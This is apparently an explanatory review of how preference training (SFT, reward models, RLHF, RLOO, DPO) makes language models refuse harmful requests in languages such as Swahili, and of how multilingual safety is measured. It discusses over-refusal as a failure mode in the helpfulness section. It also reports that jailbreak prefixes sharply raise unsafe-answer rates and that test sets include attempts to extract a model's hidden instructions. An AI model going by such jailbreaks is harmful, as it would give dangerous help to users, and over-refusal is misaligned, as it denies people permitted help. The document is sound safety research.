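# Training language models to be harmless in many languages with preference data and reward models

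## How preference training works, and why safety differs between languages

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Developers use it to make models more helpful and more harmless, meaning that the model refuses requests whose answers would help someone do damage. Most existing comparisons are in English, but people use the models in many other languages.

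A large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text, picks one, appends it and repeats. It learns to do this in pretraining, when developers train it to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents. Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on the mathematics of the field by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026). After pretraining alone, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given an unfinished sentence about the US president in 2006, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then ran on into Jeb Bush, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which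 has had further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

That further training traditionally has three stages, which Lambert traces to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reproduce good answers. Reward modelling trains a second model to score answers as a human judge would. Reward optimization then trains the first model to give higher-scoring answers. Developers now add other stages, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable solutions, but Lambert still treats preference training as a core part of the sequence.

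As a running example, suppose a user asks in Swahili, *Nawezaje kuingia nyumbani kwa jirani yangu ili niibe?* ("How can I get into my neighbour's house to steal?"). This question is the prompt, $x$. One possible answer is a refusal, *Siwezi kukusaidia kuiba* ("I can't help you steal"). Another begins *Kwanza* ("First") and gives directions. A judge who wants a harmless model prefers the refusal, so the refusal is the chosen answer $y_w$ (w for "wins") and the directions are the rejected answer $y_l$ (l for "loses"). The prompt and the two answers make one preference pair.

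### Supervised fine-tuning: the refusal alone

SFT needs only the prompt and the answer to imitate. For the Swahili example its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = -\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,j} \mid x,\, y_{w,<j})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$. The sum runs over the tokens of the refusal, each predicted from the prompt and the tokens before it. The prompt's tokens do not count towards the loss, as Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to Basics*. If the model assigns the first refusal token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds only 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce these terms across many examples at once.

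This formula does not include the burglary directions. Their probability may well fall, since all probabilities must add up to one and the refusal has taken a larger share, but no term in the formula specifically lowers it. SFT uses only the refusal from the Swahili pair, so the model is not trained on the comparison between the two responses.

Lambert describes SFT as updating the model token by token, so that it produces certain features more regularly in text that resembles the training examples. Preference methods compare whole answers and also show the model what to avoid, and Lambert says they generalize much better across domains. Zeng and colleagues likewise find that models trained with SFT alone usually do worse than models that also go through the later training stages. Both judgements concern answers in general. Whether they hold for refusals in a second language has to be tested,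 because it can't be inferred from the loss.

### The reward model

Developers typically collect comparisons by having the fine-tuned model write two answers to a prompt and asking a person which is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that these judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. The reward model trained on these judgements is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with one extra layer, which outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$.

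A person only supplied an order, so something has to connect orders with numbers. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

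$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the refusal and the directions have equal scores, the predicted preference for the refusal is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the refusal scores two points higher, the prediction rises to 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, with the strongest push on pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

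The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A Swahili prompt is a different prompt from its English original, so the loss does not put the scores of the two languages on one scale. A reward model could score every Swahili answer two points below its English counterpart and still order every pair correctly, so a low average score in Swahili does not prove that the answers or the reward model are bad.

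The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that preferences form a consistent ranking, but pooled judgements may not. Zeng and colleagues construct an example in which three people each rank three answers consistently, yet two prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Developers who pool raters with different ideas of what counts as harmful can expect some cycles like it.

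### Optimizing the reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over a set of prompts. The first term is the expected score of the model's own answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as SFT left it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures that drift as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers the model writes, and the number $\beta$ sets how much the drift costs.

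Training includes the penalty because the reward model only approximates a judge. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because the model's text loses coherence without it.

The best possible solution of this objective has an exact form:

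$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the refusal and the directions were the only possible answers, that the reference model refuses 20% of the time, and that the refusal scores two points higher. With $\beta = 1$ the optimal model refuses 65% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it refuses 93% of the time. The starting point matters as much as the score: an answer to which the reference model gives no probability at all stays at zero, whatever its reward. A model that practically never refuses in Swahili starts from a poor position even if the reward model is flawless.

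Computing $\pi^*$ directly would mean summing over every possible answer, so developers approach it step by step. The long-standing algorithm for this, proximal policy optimization (PPO), can require up to four models in memory. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is simpler. For each prompt the model samples $k$ answers, and each answer's reward is compared with the mean reward of the others:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

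$R$ is the reward after subtraction of the KL penalty, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make answer $y_i$ more likely. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, used two samples per prompt, and with $k = 2$ the formula shrinks to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big]\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

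Suppose one sample is the Swahili refusal and the other is the directions. If the refusal scores higher, the update raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the directions, with the same weight on each. If both samples are directions with the same reward, the first bracket is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Best-of-n uses the reward model without any further training. The model samples $n$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score:

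$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}} r(x,y), \qquad y_1, \dots, y_n \sim \pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

If a model refuses the Swahili prompt 20% of the time, eight samples will include at least one refusal 83% of the time, and a sound reward model will then pick a refusal. This best-of-n method requires computing eight answers to every question. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) favour best-of-n in some of their analyses because it lets them test the reward model without the complications of reinforcement learning.

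### Direct preference optimization: the contrast

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ is the part nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Write $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of an answer. With the language model being trained in place of $\pi^*$, the loss becomes

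$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

At the start, $\rho$ is 1 for both answers and the loss is 0.69, the value for a coin toss. The loss falls as $\rho$ for the refusal rises relative to $\rho$ for the directions. The gradient has one part that raises the probability of $y_w$, another that lowers the probability of $y_l$, and a weight that grows when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight can make the model's text degenerate.

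So DPO learns from the contrast between the refusal and the burglary directions. This is also a weakness, because the loss doesn't measure the refusal's probability on its own. The loss can fall while the refusal becomes *less* likely, provided the directions' probability falls faster. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three answers. The reference model splits its probability evenly between the first two and gives none to the third, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first beats the second. A model that drops the second answer and moves part of its probability to the third minimizes the DPO loss, although nobody judged the third answer. The RLHF solution cannot give the third answer any probability. In Swahili, the third answer might be a garbled sentence or one in English.

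### Offline and online training

DPO learns offline from a fixed set of preference pairs, while RLOO learns online from new answers that the model generates throughout training and the reward model scores.

| Method | What it uses for the Swahili prompt | Does the model write answers during training? | Does the model itself change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The refusal | No | Yes |
| DPO | The refusal and the directions, as a pair | No | Yes |
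| RLOO | Its own sampled answers and their scores | Yes | Yes |
| Best-of-n | Its own sampled answers and their scores | No training takes place | No |

Offline training takes less compute and is easier to set up, but the pairs may not resemble what the model would write. Zeng and colleagues warn that DPO performs worse when the pairs cover few of the possible answers or differ from the model's own output. This is likely in a language whose pairs were machine-translated.

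The evidence on which kind of preference training works better is mixed. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed at least as well as PPO in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Ahmadian and colleagues later found that RLOO outperformed both on every dataset and model they tried. Zeng and colleagues cite a comparison on a public set of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, in which GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and judged the rest ties. None of the three comparisons tested refusals in a second language.

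### High-resource and low-resource languages

Every method so far needs text in the target language, whether as refusals to imitate, pairs to compare or answers for a reward model to score. Languages are classed as high-, medium- or low-resource by how much text and labelled data is available for training. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a multilingual safety training method, classes English and Chinese as high-resource, Korean and Arabic as medium, and Bengali and Swahili as low.

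The label depends little on the number of speakers, and it can change from one model to the next. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chinese made up 0.13% of the pretraining data of Meta's LLaMA-2. Chinese is one of two dominant languages in Qwen2.5, a model developed in China.

Preference data are even scarcer than ordinary text. Wu and colleagues explain that developers can gather unlabelled text from existing documents and can often build SFT data automatically, but comparisons in principle require human judgements. These judgements also become outdated as a model learns to exploit its reward model, so developers ideally collect new ones. Dang and colleagues describe high-quality preference data as "virtually non-existent" in many languages, and add that most attempts to generate the data with a language model have also been in English.

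*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the field centred on English and that the gap between English and other languages was growing. According to the position paper *Position: Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI*, companies tend to begin safety work in other languages later than they begin supporting those languages, and to do it with translated datasets, fewer raters and less adversarial testing.

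### Why a refusal in English may not survive translation

Suppose a developer runs all three stages in English, and the model learns to refuse the burglary question in English. Someone then asks it the same question in Swahili. None of the losses above included Swahili examples, so training never directly rewarded refusing in Swahili. Whether the model refuses depends on how similarly it represents the two questions internally, which pretraining largely determined. A model can understand a Swahili question well enough to answer it and still fail to connect it with what it learned about refusing.

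In an early study, Wang and colleagues took 2,800 test prompts, had professional translators check versions in ten widely spoken languages, and gave them to four chat models of the time. Averaged over the models, 8.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 22.9% in the other languages. ChatGPT's rate rose from 1.0% in English to 8.1% in Chinese, 21.0% in Japanese and 37.4% in Bengali. When asked to play a rich heir who mocks the poor, it refused in English but complied in Chinese. ChatGPT also judged the answers, using machine translations of them. Human annotators found its judgments correct in 88.5% of the cases they checked, so small differences between languages mean little, but the gap between 1.0% and 37.4% is too large to dismiss as judging error.

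The problem has outlasted those models. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) narrowed about 1,500 papers to 50 relevant studies and concluded that safety learned in English does not transfer reliably. They name causes including uneven pretraining coverage, too little preference data from native speakers, and poor transfer of the model's internal representations of safety.

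The remedy depends on the cause. If a model is less safe in Swahili because it lacks Swahili preference data, adding Swahili preference pairs should fix the problem. *The Language Barrier* (2024) tested this idea by translating a well-known English preference dataset into several languages and training on it with SFT and with RLHF. Both methods made the model less harmful in high-resource languages but had little or no effect in low-resource ones, where answers also tended to be less relevant to the question. This suggests that the cause lies in pretraining, although poor translations could produce a similar result.

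Other work has looked for the safety gap inside the model. *MPO* translated 100 items from a safety dataset into each target language and measured the reward gap, which is how much more likely a model is to produce the safe answer than the unsafe one. In three open models, the gap was markedly smaller in lower-resource languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared models' internal representations of harmful prompts. Within one language, literal translations and culturally adapted versions of a prompt had similar representations, but both were only weakly connected to the model's English representation of harm. This evidence is correlational, as the paper stresses. It fits the idea that Swahili prompts fail to trigger the safety behavior learned from English training, but doesn't prove it.

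A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests in Swahili therefore needs a training signal for Swahili, either from preference pairs in Swahili or from a reward model trained on English that scores Swahili answers. English is then the source language and Swahili the target language. The attempt has worked if the gains in harmlessness carry over to the target language and the model stays helpful there. A model that answered every Swahili prompt with *Siwezi kukusaidia* ("I can't help you") would be harmless but would not help Swahili speakers.

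## Measuring harmful and helpful answers in each language

A claim that training made a model safer in Swahili depends on which harmful prompts the developer tried, who judged the answers, how nonsensical answers were counted, and whether anyone checked that the model was still useful. Any of these choices can change the result substantially, so developers should make them before training and keep them fixed afterwards.

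### The counting rule

A model asked in Swahili how to break into a neighbour's house may refuse or give directions. It may also do neither, and repeat one phrase over and over or answer some other question. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, call these answers safe, unsafe and invalid. *The Language Barrier* uses nearly the same classes under the names harmless, harmful and irrelevant. With $S$, $U$ and $I$ for the number of answers in each class and $N$ for the total, the common rates are

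$$\text{unsafe rate} = \frac{U}{N} \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{U+I}{N}$$

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{U}{U+S} \qquad \text{following rate} = 1-\frac{I}{N}$$

A refusal counts as "following" here because it shows that the model recognized the request. Papers also use the same terms differently. *MPO* counts every answer except a meaningful refusal as a successful attack, while Deng and colleagues count only answers with unsafe content.

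Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, provide a good example of how much the rule matters. They trained Qwen-3-8B, an open model, to carry its English safety behaviour into other languages, and tested it on 315 harmful prompts in Swahili. The attack success rate fell from 94.92% to 63.81%, which still sounds dreadful. But 57.14% of the answers were invalid and only 6.67% were unsafe, which leaves 36.19% safe. In whole answers, that is 180 invalid, 21 unsafe and 114 safe. Leaving out the invalid ones gives a harmful rate of

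$$\frac{6.67}{6.67+36.19} \approx 15.6\%$$

The same 315 answers to harmful prompts give very different rates depending on what is counted. The model gave harmful content in 6.7% of them and failed to give a proper refusal in 63.8%. Counting only relevant answers, 15.6% contained harmful content, but there were only 135 of these, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 23%.

Safe answers in Swahili rose from 16 to 114 after training, but the results don't show whether the harmful rate, the share of valid answers that were unsafe, fell. Qin and colleagues split failures into unsafe and invalid only for the trained models. If just three of the untrained model's 299 failures were unsafe, its harmful rate was 3/19, or 15.8%, and training did not change it. If all 299 were unsafe, the rate fell from 95%. One sample answer suggests that at least some of the failures came from poor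 Swahili. The untrained model treated a question about selling a relative for sex as one about wedding money, then repeated a phrase until it reached its length limit. After training, the model identified the harm in its English reasoning, but its Swahili answer was still incoherent.

The rule can also change which model looks safer. The table below gives results on the same 315 Swahili prompts. Deng and colleagues tested the first three models with GPT-4 as the judge, and Qin and colleagues tested the last with GPT-4o as the judge.

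| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid | Attack success rate | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.1% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 7.9% | 6.5% |
| Llama-2-chat | 58.7% | 2.9% | 38.4% | 41.3% | 4.6% |
| Vicuna | 5.7% | 41.0% | 53.3% | 94.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B after training | 36.2% | 6.7% | 57.1% | 63.8% | 15.6% |

Llama-2-chat, an early chat model from Meta, has lower unsafe and harmful rates than GPT-4. But it gives invalid answers to more than a third of the prompts, so few Swahili speakers would consider it the better model. Vicuna, an open model without safety tuning, gave 129 unsafe answers out of 315, and its attack success rate is almost the same as that of the untrained Qwen-3-8B.

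The harmful rate has the opposite weakness, because it can be based on very few answers. In *The Language Barrier*, Llama 2 before any safety training had a harmful rate of 80.4% in low-resource languages and a following rate of 24.8%, so the harmful rate describes only about a quarter of the answers. After reinforcement learning the following rate was 23.6%, so the finding that this training barely helped in those languages is also based on about a quarter of the answers.

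An average over languages can hide a high rate in one of them. The untrained Qwen-3-8B had a mean attack success rate of 21.68% over ten languages, and Swahili alone contributed 9.5 of those points. Deng and colleagues also considered a stricter measure, in which an attacker tries each harmful question in every language and succeeds if any version gets an unsafe answer. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 10.19% of prompts on average in the nine non-English languages, but this attacker would have succeeded with 44.76% of the questions.

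### The judge

Few teams can pay native speakers to read thousands of answers in ten languages, so the usual procedure is to machine-translate each answer into English and have a strong model classify it. The model receives the question, the translated answer and short definitions of the classes, and returns one label.

Deng and colleagues checked this procedure in a pilot. They machine-translated 15 harmful English prompts into 30 languages, collected ChatGPT's answers and translated those into English. Human evaluators and GPT-4 then both labelled the translations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

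$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two raters would agree half the time by chance and actually agree 93% of the time, kappa is 0.86, which is high.

The kappa of 0.86 between people and GPT-4 is narrower evidence than its later use suggests. Both read the same English text, and there were only 15 prompts per language. If the translator had turned broken Swahili into a fluent English refusal, both would have called it safe and kappa would not have dropped. *MPO* cites the 0.86 to support its own evaluation, which uses a different judge (GPT-4o) on answers from different models and counts invalid answers as failures.

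Qin and colleagues ran a larger check, in which five annotators labelled 1,956 answers and agreed with GPT-4o more than 97% of the time. These annotators also worked from English translations, as the paper acknowledges, and the sample came only from models trained with the paper's own method. They agreed with one another least often on invalid answers, the class that matters most for Swahili (90.2%, against about 96% for the other two classes).

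Scores depend on which model judges the answers. Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 judge the same answers. Their trained models beat the untrained ones under all three judges, but the ranking of the methods changed. One variant of DPO, applied to Llama 3, had an attack success rate of 6.44% under GPT-4o and 1.41% under GPT-5.5. It did worse than both versions of the paper's own method under GPT-4o, but beat one of them under GPT-5.5. All three judges agreed on whether an answer passed or failed for about 85% of 280,000 answers. A difference of a few points between two methods may therefore come from the choice of judge.

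A newer judge model isn't necessarily better. Wang and colleagues took 100 answers on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 disagreed and had people judge which model was right. ChatGPT was right in 76 cases, and GPT-4 had wrongly called 70 safe answers unsafe.

### Where translation errors enter

Translation can introduce errors into both the prompts and the answers. A badly translated prompt may ask something different from the original, so that the model answers a milder or meaningless question. When Wang and colleagues had professionals proofread Google's translations of their prompts, the first round changed 15.5% of them and the second another 3.4%. Such errors may not change the overall results much. When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate went from 10.19% to 11.15%. But this is an average over nine languages, so we can't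 infer much from it about any one of them.

Translating a model's answers into English before judging them can repair a garbled answer or distort a good one. It also hides which language the model replied in. Llama-2-chat tended to answer in English whatever the language of the prompt, and after translation an English refusal looks the same as a Swahili one. Deng and colleagues argue that judging safety is fairly simple and does not need high-quality translation. This is plausible for a flat refusal or a list of burglary tools, but less so for an insult whose force depends on local history.

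The best check is to have native speakers read the original answers. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) did this in six languages for Aya, a family of multilingual models. The native speakers marked far more answers as harmful than GPT-4 did.

### The test prompts

Four sets of harmful prompts recur in this research.

| Test set | Languages | Prompts per language | Where the prompts come from | How they reached the other languages |
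|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 10, with Swahili | 315 | English safety tests | Native speakers translated them |
| XSafety | 10, without Swahili | 2,800 | Mostly a Chinese benchmark | Machine translation, then professional proofreading |
| Aya Red-teaming | 8, without Swahili | 782 to 1,009 | Native speakers wrote them | Each language has its own |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, as Qin and colleagues translated it | 10, with Swahili | 500 | English, mostly written by models | GPT-4o translated them |

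Deng and colleagues built the MultiJail prompt set after their pilot. It combines the 15 pilot prompts, which come from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, with 300 opening lines from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers from Anthropic's models. A second group of native speakers checked a sample of the translations. Each prompt can be used alone or behind a jailbreak, an added instruction designed to defeat the model's safety training. With one popular English jailbreak in front, ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose from 0.63% to 72.06% in English and from 7.94% to 83.49% in Swahili, and most of the relative difference between languages disappeared. A test with jailbreaks may therefore miss the gap between languages that a developer wants to close.

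XSafety, from Wang and colleagues, has 200 prompts for each of 14 safety issues, including insults, crime, mental health and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Thirteen of the issues come from a benchmark for Chinese models. The team removed sentences tied to China and let translators adapt the rest. The fourteenth issue, physical safety, uses English multiple-choice questions, which can be scored without a judge because each has a known answer.

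Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) built *PKU-SafeRLHF* for training. It contains 44,600 prompts, 63.6% of them written by one language model, and 265,000 question-answer pairs labelled for 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity. Annotators rated helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so a developer can tell a useful answer from a safe one. There is no single multilingual version. Qin and colleagues kept prompts from the test split for which both recorded answers were unsafe and at least moderately severe, drew 500 at random and translated them. A check with GPT-5.5 found 481 of the 500 clearly harmful. *MPO* instead drew 100 items for training and translated them with Google Translate. Two papers that report using PKU-SafeRLHF may therefore have few prompts in common, and a developer who trains on some of it must keep those prompts out of the test.

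### Translated and locally written prompts

Translating prompts keeps the question the same across languages, so if a model refuses a request in English but complies with its Swahili translation, the language caused the difference. But the questions still reflect the concerns of people who speak the source language.

For Aya Red-teaming, Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages to write their own harmful prompts and mark each as global or local. A prompt is global if people anywhere would recognize the harm, as in a request for help with suicide, and local if recognizing it requires knowledge of a place. One speaker wrote a prompt in Filipino asking why the Badjao, an indigenous people whom the Philippine school system has left out, should not be educated. A judge who doesn't know about this exclusion could mistake the question for clumsy curiosity. About a third of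 the 7,419 prompts are local, with the share ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

Locally written prompts make it hard to compare languages, because writers in one language may have produced harsher questions than writers in another. A higher rate of harmful answers in Hindi than in French need not mean that the model is less safe in Hindi. Aakanksha and colleagues therefore tested on both the original prompts and the English prompts translated into every other language. The translated prompts support comparisons between languages, while the original prompts can catch problems that translation misses. In French, training reduced harmful answers overall but increased them on local prompts. None of the four sets has locally written prompts in Swahili, so a developer working on Swahili would have to commission some.

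### Helpfulness

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on every measure described so far, so detecting this problem requires harmless prompts. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The hardest cases are harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to get into one's own house after losing the key.

For ordinary requests, the usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to another model's. Reports should give ties and losses as well, because a win rate below 50% can still be a lead. In the comparison that Zeng and colleagues cite, PPO won 42% of the time and DPO 30%, with ties making up the other 28%. If each tie counts as half a win, PPO's rate becomes 56%. Aakanksha and colleagues report a 48% win rate for one of their trained models against the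 model it started from. That is a small loss if there were no ties, but a lead of 48% to 42% if a tenth of the comparisons were ties.

Ability tests don't need a judge to score the answers. MMMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems. Here too, an average across languages can hide a large drop in one of them. When Qin and colleagues trained Llama 3 with DPO for comparison, its MMMLU score fell only from 62.5% to 61.6% in English, but from 36.4% to 17.4% in Swahili. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Neither test covers Vietnamese or Javanese, two of MultiJail's ten languages, and picking the right option doesn't show that a model can write a helpful paragraph.

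### A minimum set of measurements

Someone who claims to have made a model harmless in a new language should report at least the following, before and after training, for that language and for English:

- The number of safe, unsafe and invalid answers to the same harmful prompts, with the jailbreak, if any, and the sampling settings stated. Readers can then work out whichever rate they prefer.
- The same three counts for harmful prompts that native speakers wrote.
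- How often the model replied in the language of the question.
- Native speakers' labels for a sample of the original, untranslated answers, drawn from every model in the comparison and compared with the automatic judge's labels.
- The over-refusal rate on harmless prompts, including benign twins.
- Wins, ties and losses on ordinary requests, plus an ability test where one exists for the language.

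## Building preference pairs and choosing their languages

A developer who wants a model to refuse the burglary question in Swahili could machine-translate English preference pairs, but *The Language Barrier* found that this had little or no effect in low-resource languages. Other teams have changed who writes the answers and which languages go into the training data. Most of their results concern general answer quality, but a 2026 experiment examined similar questions for refusals.

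### Translating from English

In *Okapi*, Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to apply RLHF to 26 languages other than English, including Bengali, Nepali and Kannada. They took 52,000 English instructions from a public dataset, had a language model write 106,000 more, and had ChatGPT translate each instruction and an answer to it into every language. They translated the answers instead of having ChatGPT write new ones in each language because they expected ChatGPT to make more errors and produce more toxic content outside English.

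Okapi's preference comparisons use answers that the model in training wrote in the target language, several for each translated instruction. Later papers sometimes misdescribe them as translated English pairs. ChatGPT translated the answers into English and ranked them from 1 to 4, without ties, for correctness, coherence and naturalness. The comparisons therefore cover text that the model actually produces. But ChatGPT judged naturalness from an English translation, which can hide clumsy Nepali. None of the three criteria concerns harm, so clear instructions for a burglary could easily outrank a refusal.

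Lai and colleagues found that RLHF generally beat SFT on their benchmarks. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) still uses the 42,000 comparisons per language from their Okapi work.

Translated text tends to keep traces of the source language, such as its word order and set phrases. Linguists call this translationese. An English refusal that begins "I'm afraid I can't help" might become *Ninaogopa siwezi kukusaidia*, which a Swahili speaker would read as saying that the assistant is frightened. If that sentence is the chosen answer, the model can learn to write odd Swahili as well as to refuse.

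Translation also adds pairs without adding new comparisons. A developer who translates 10,000 pairs into 22 languages gets 220,000 more pairs, but they repeat the same 10,000 comparisons between answers, on topics that English-speaking users raised.

It is hard to say how much training on translated preference pairs harms a model. Dang and colleagues suspect that translation explains why Okapi's models later lost to multilingual models that had no preference training. But Okapi started from older models, BLOOM and LLaMA, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the translated data. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of more data and better data are hard to separate in experiments, and they did not train a model on directly translated pairs for comparison.

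### Pairing translated answers with untranslated ones

Dang and colleagues used translationese as a negative example. They started from Aya 23 8B, which Cohere had pretrained and fine-tuned for 23 languages but not yet trained on preferences. They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, and machine-translated them into the other 22 languages.

The team then generated two answers to each prompt. Cohere's Command model, which works best in English, answered the English prompt, and the team translated its answer. Command R+, which Cohere trained for multilingual use, answered the translated prompt in that prompt's language. Cohere's reward model then chose the better answer. On a separate set of ordinary prompts, it agreed with GPT-4 Turbo 87.3% of the time on average across the 23 languages. Cohere's terms forbid training on its models' output.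 The team had a special exemption, but an outside developer would need permission or different models.

The translated answer lost 91% of the time. Dang and colleagues intended something like this, since they wanted to steer the model away from translationese, and they describe the ranking as mostly a proxy for whether an answer was a translation. It means that a model can do well on the training data without learning much about good answers. Suppose it learned only to tell translated text from untranslated text, and always predicted a 91% preference for the untranslated answer. Its average loss would be

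$$-0.91\ln 0.91 - 0.09\ln 0.09 \approx 0.30$$

compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. That is more than halfway to zero without any comparison of what the answers say. The untranslated answer also always came from the stronger multilingual model, so it is impossible to tell from these pairs how much of its advantage came from better content.

This design would be risky for refusals. Suppose a developer translated English burglary directions into Swahili for the rejected answers and had a model write the chosen refusals directly in Swahili. DPO could then reduce its loss by favouring natural Swahili, and the trained model might still give burglary directions, but in more natural Swahili. The two answers in a safety pair should come from the same process, so that harmfulness is the main difference between them.

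The problem affects DPO more than RLOO, which trains on the model's own answers and never on Command's translated text. When RLOO does better than DPO in this study, the cause may be online training or the flawed pairs.

### How many languages to include

Dang and colleagues trained models on four mixtures of languages. Three mixtures each had 50,000 prompts in total, so adding languages meant fewer prompts per language. The fourth had 10,000 prompts in every language. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Aya 23 8B on 200 ordinary instructions per language, with ties allowed. In the table, the lead is the win rate minus the loss rate, averaged over all 23 languages.

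| Training mixture | Prompts per language | DPO win rate | DPO lead | RLOO win rate | RLOO lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 50,000 | 43.3% | 2.7 | 46.4% | 7.5 |
| Five languages | 10,000 | 43.8% | 4.7 | 54.4% | 18.6 |
| All 23, same total | about 2,200 | 47.0% | 9.9 | 54.0% | 16.0 |
| All 23, larger total | 10,000 | 50.2% | 11.2 | 53.4% | 16.4 |

A difference of up to about two points between two win rates could be chance, even if all 4,600 comparisons behind each average were independent. The three multilingual RLOO runs are therefore practically tied, and nearly all of RLOO's gain came from going from one language to five. DPO needed all 23 languages for a clear gain. In the last step, its win rate rose from 47.0% to 50.2%, but its loss rate also rose, so its lead (wins minus losses) grew by only 1.3 points. On a separate summarization test in 15 languages, RLOO's win rate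 did rise with more training languages, from 65.1% with five to 70.7% with 23.

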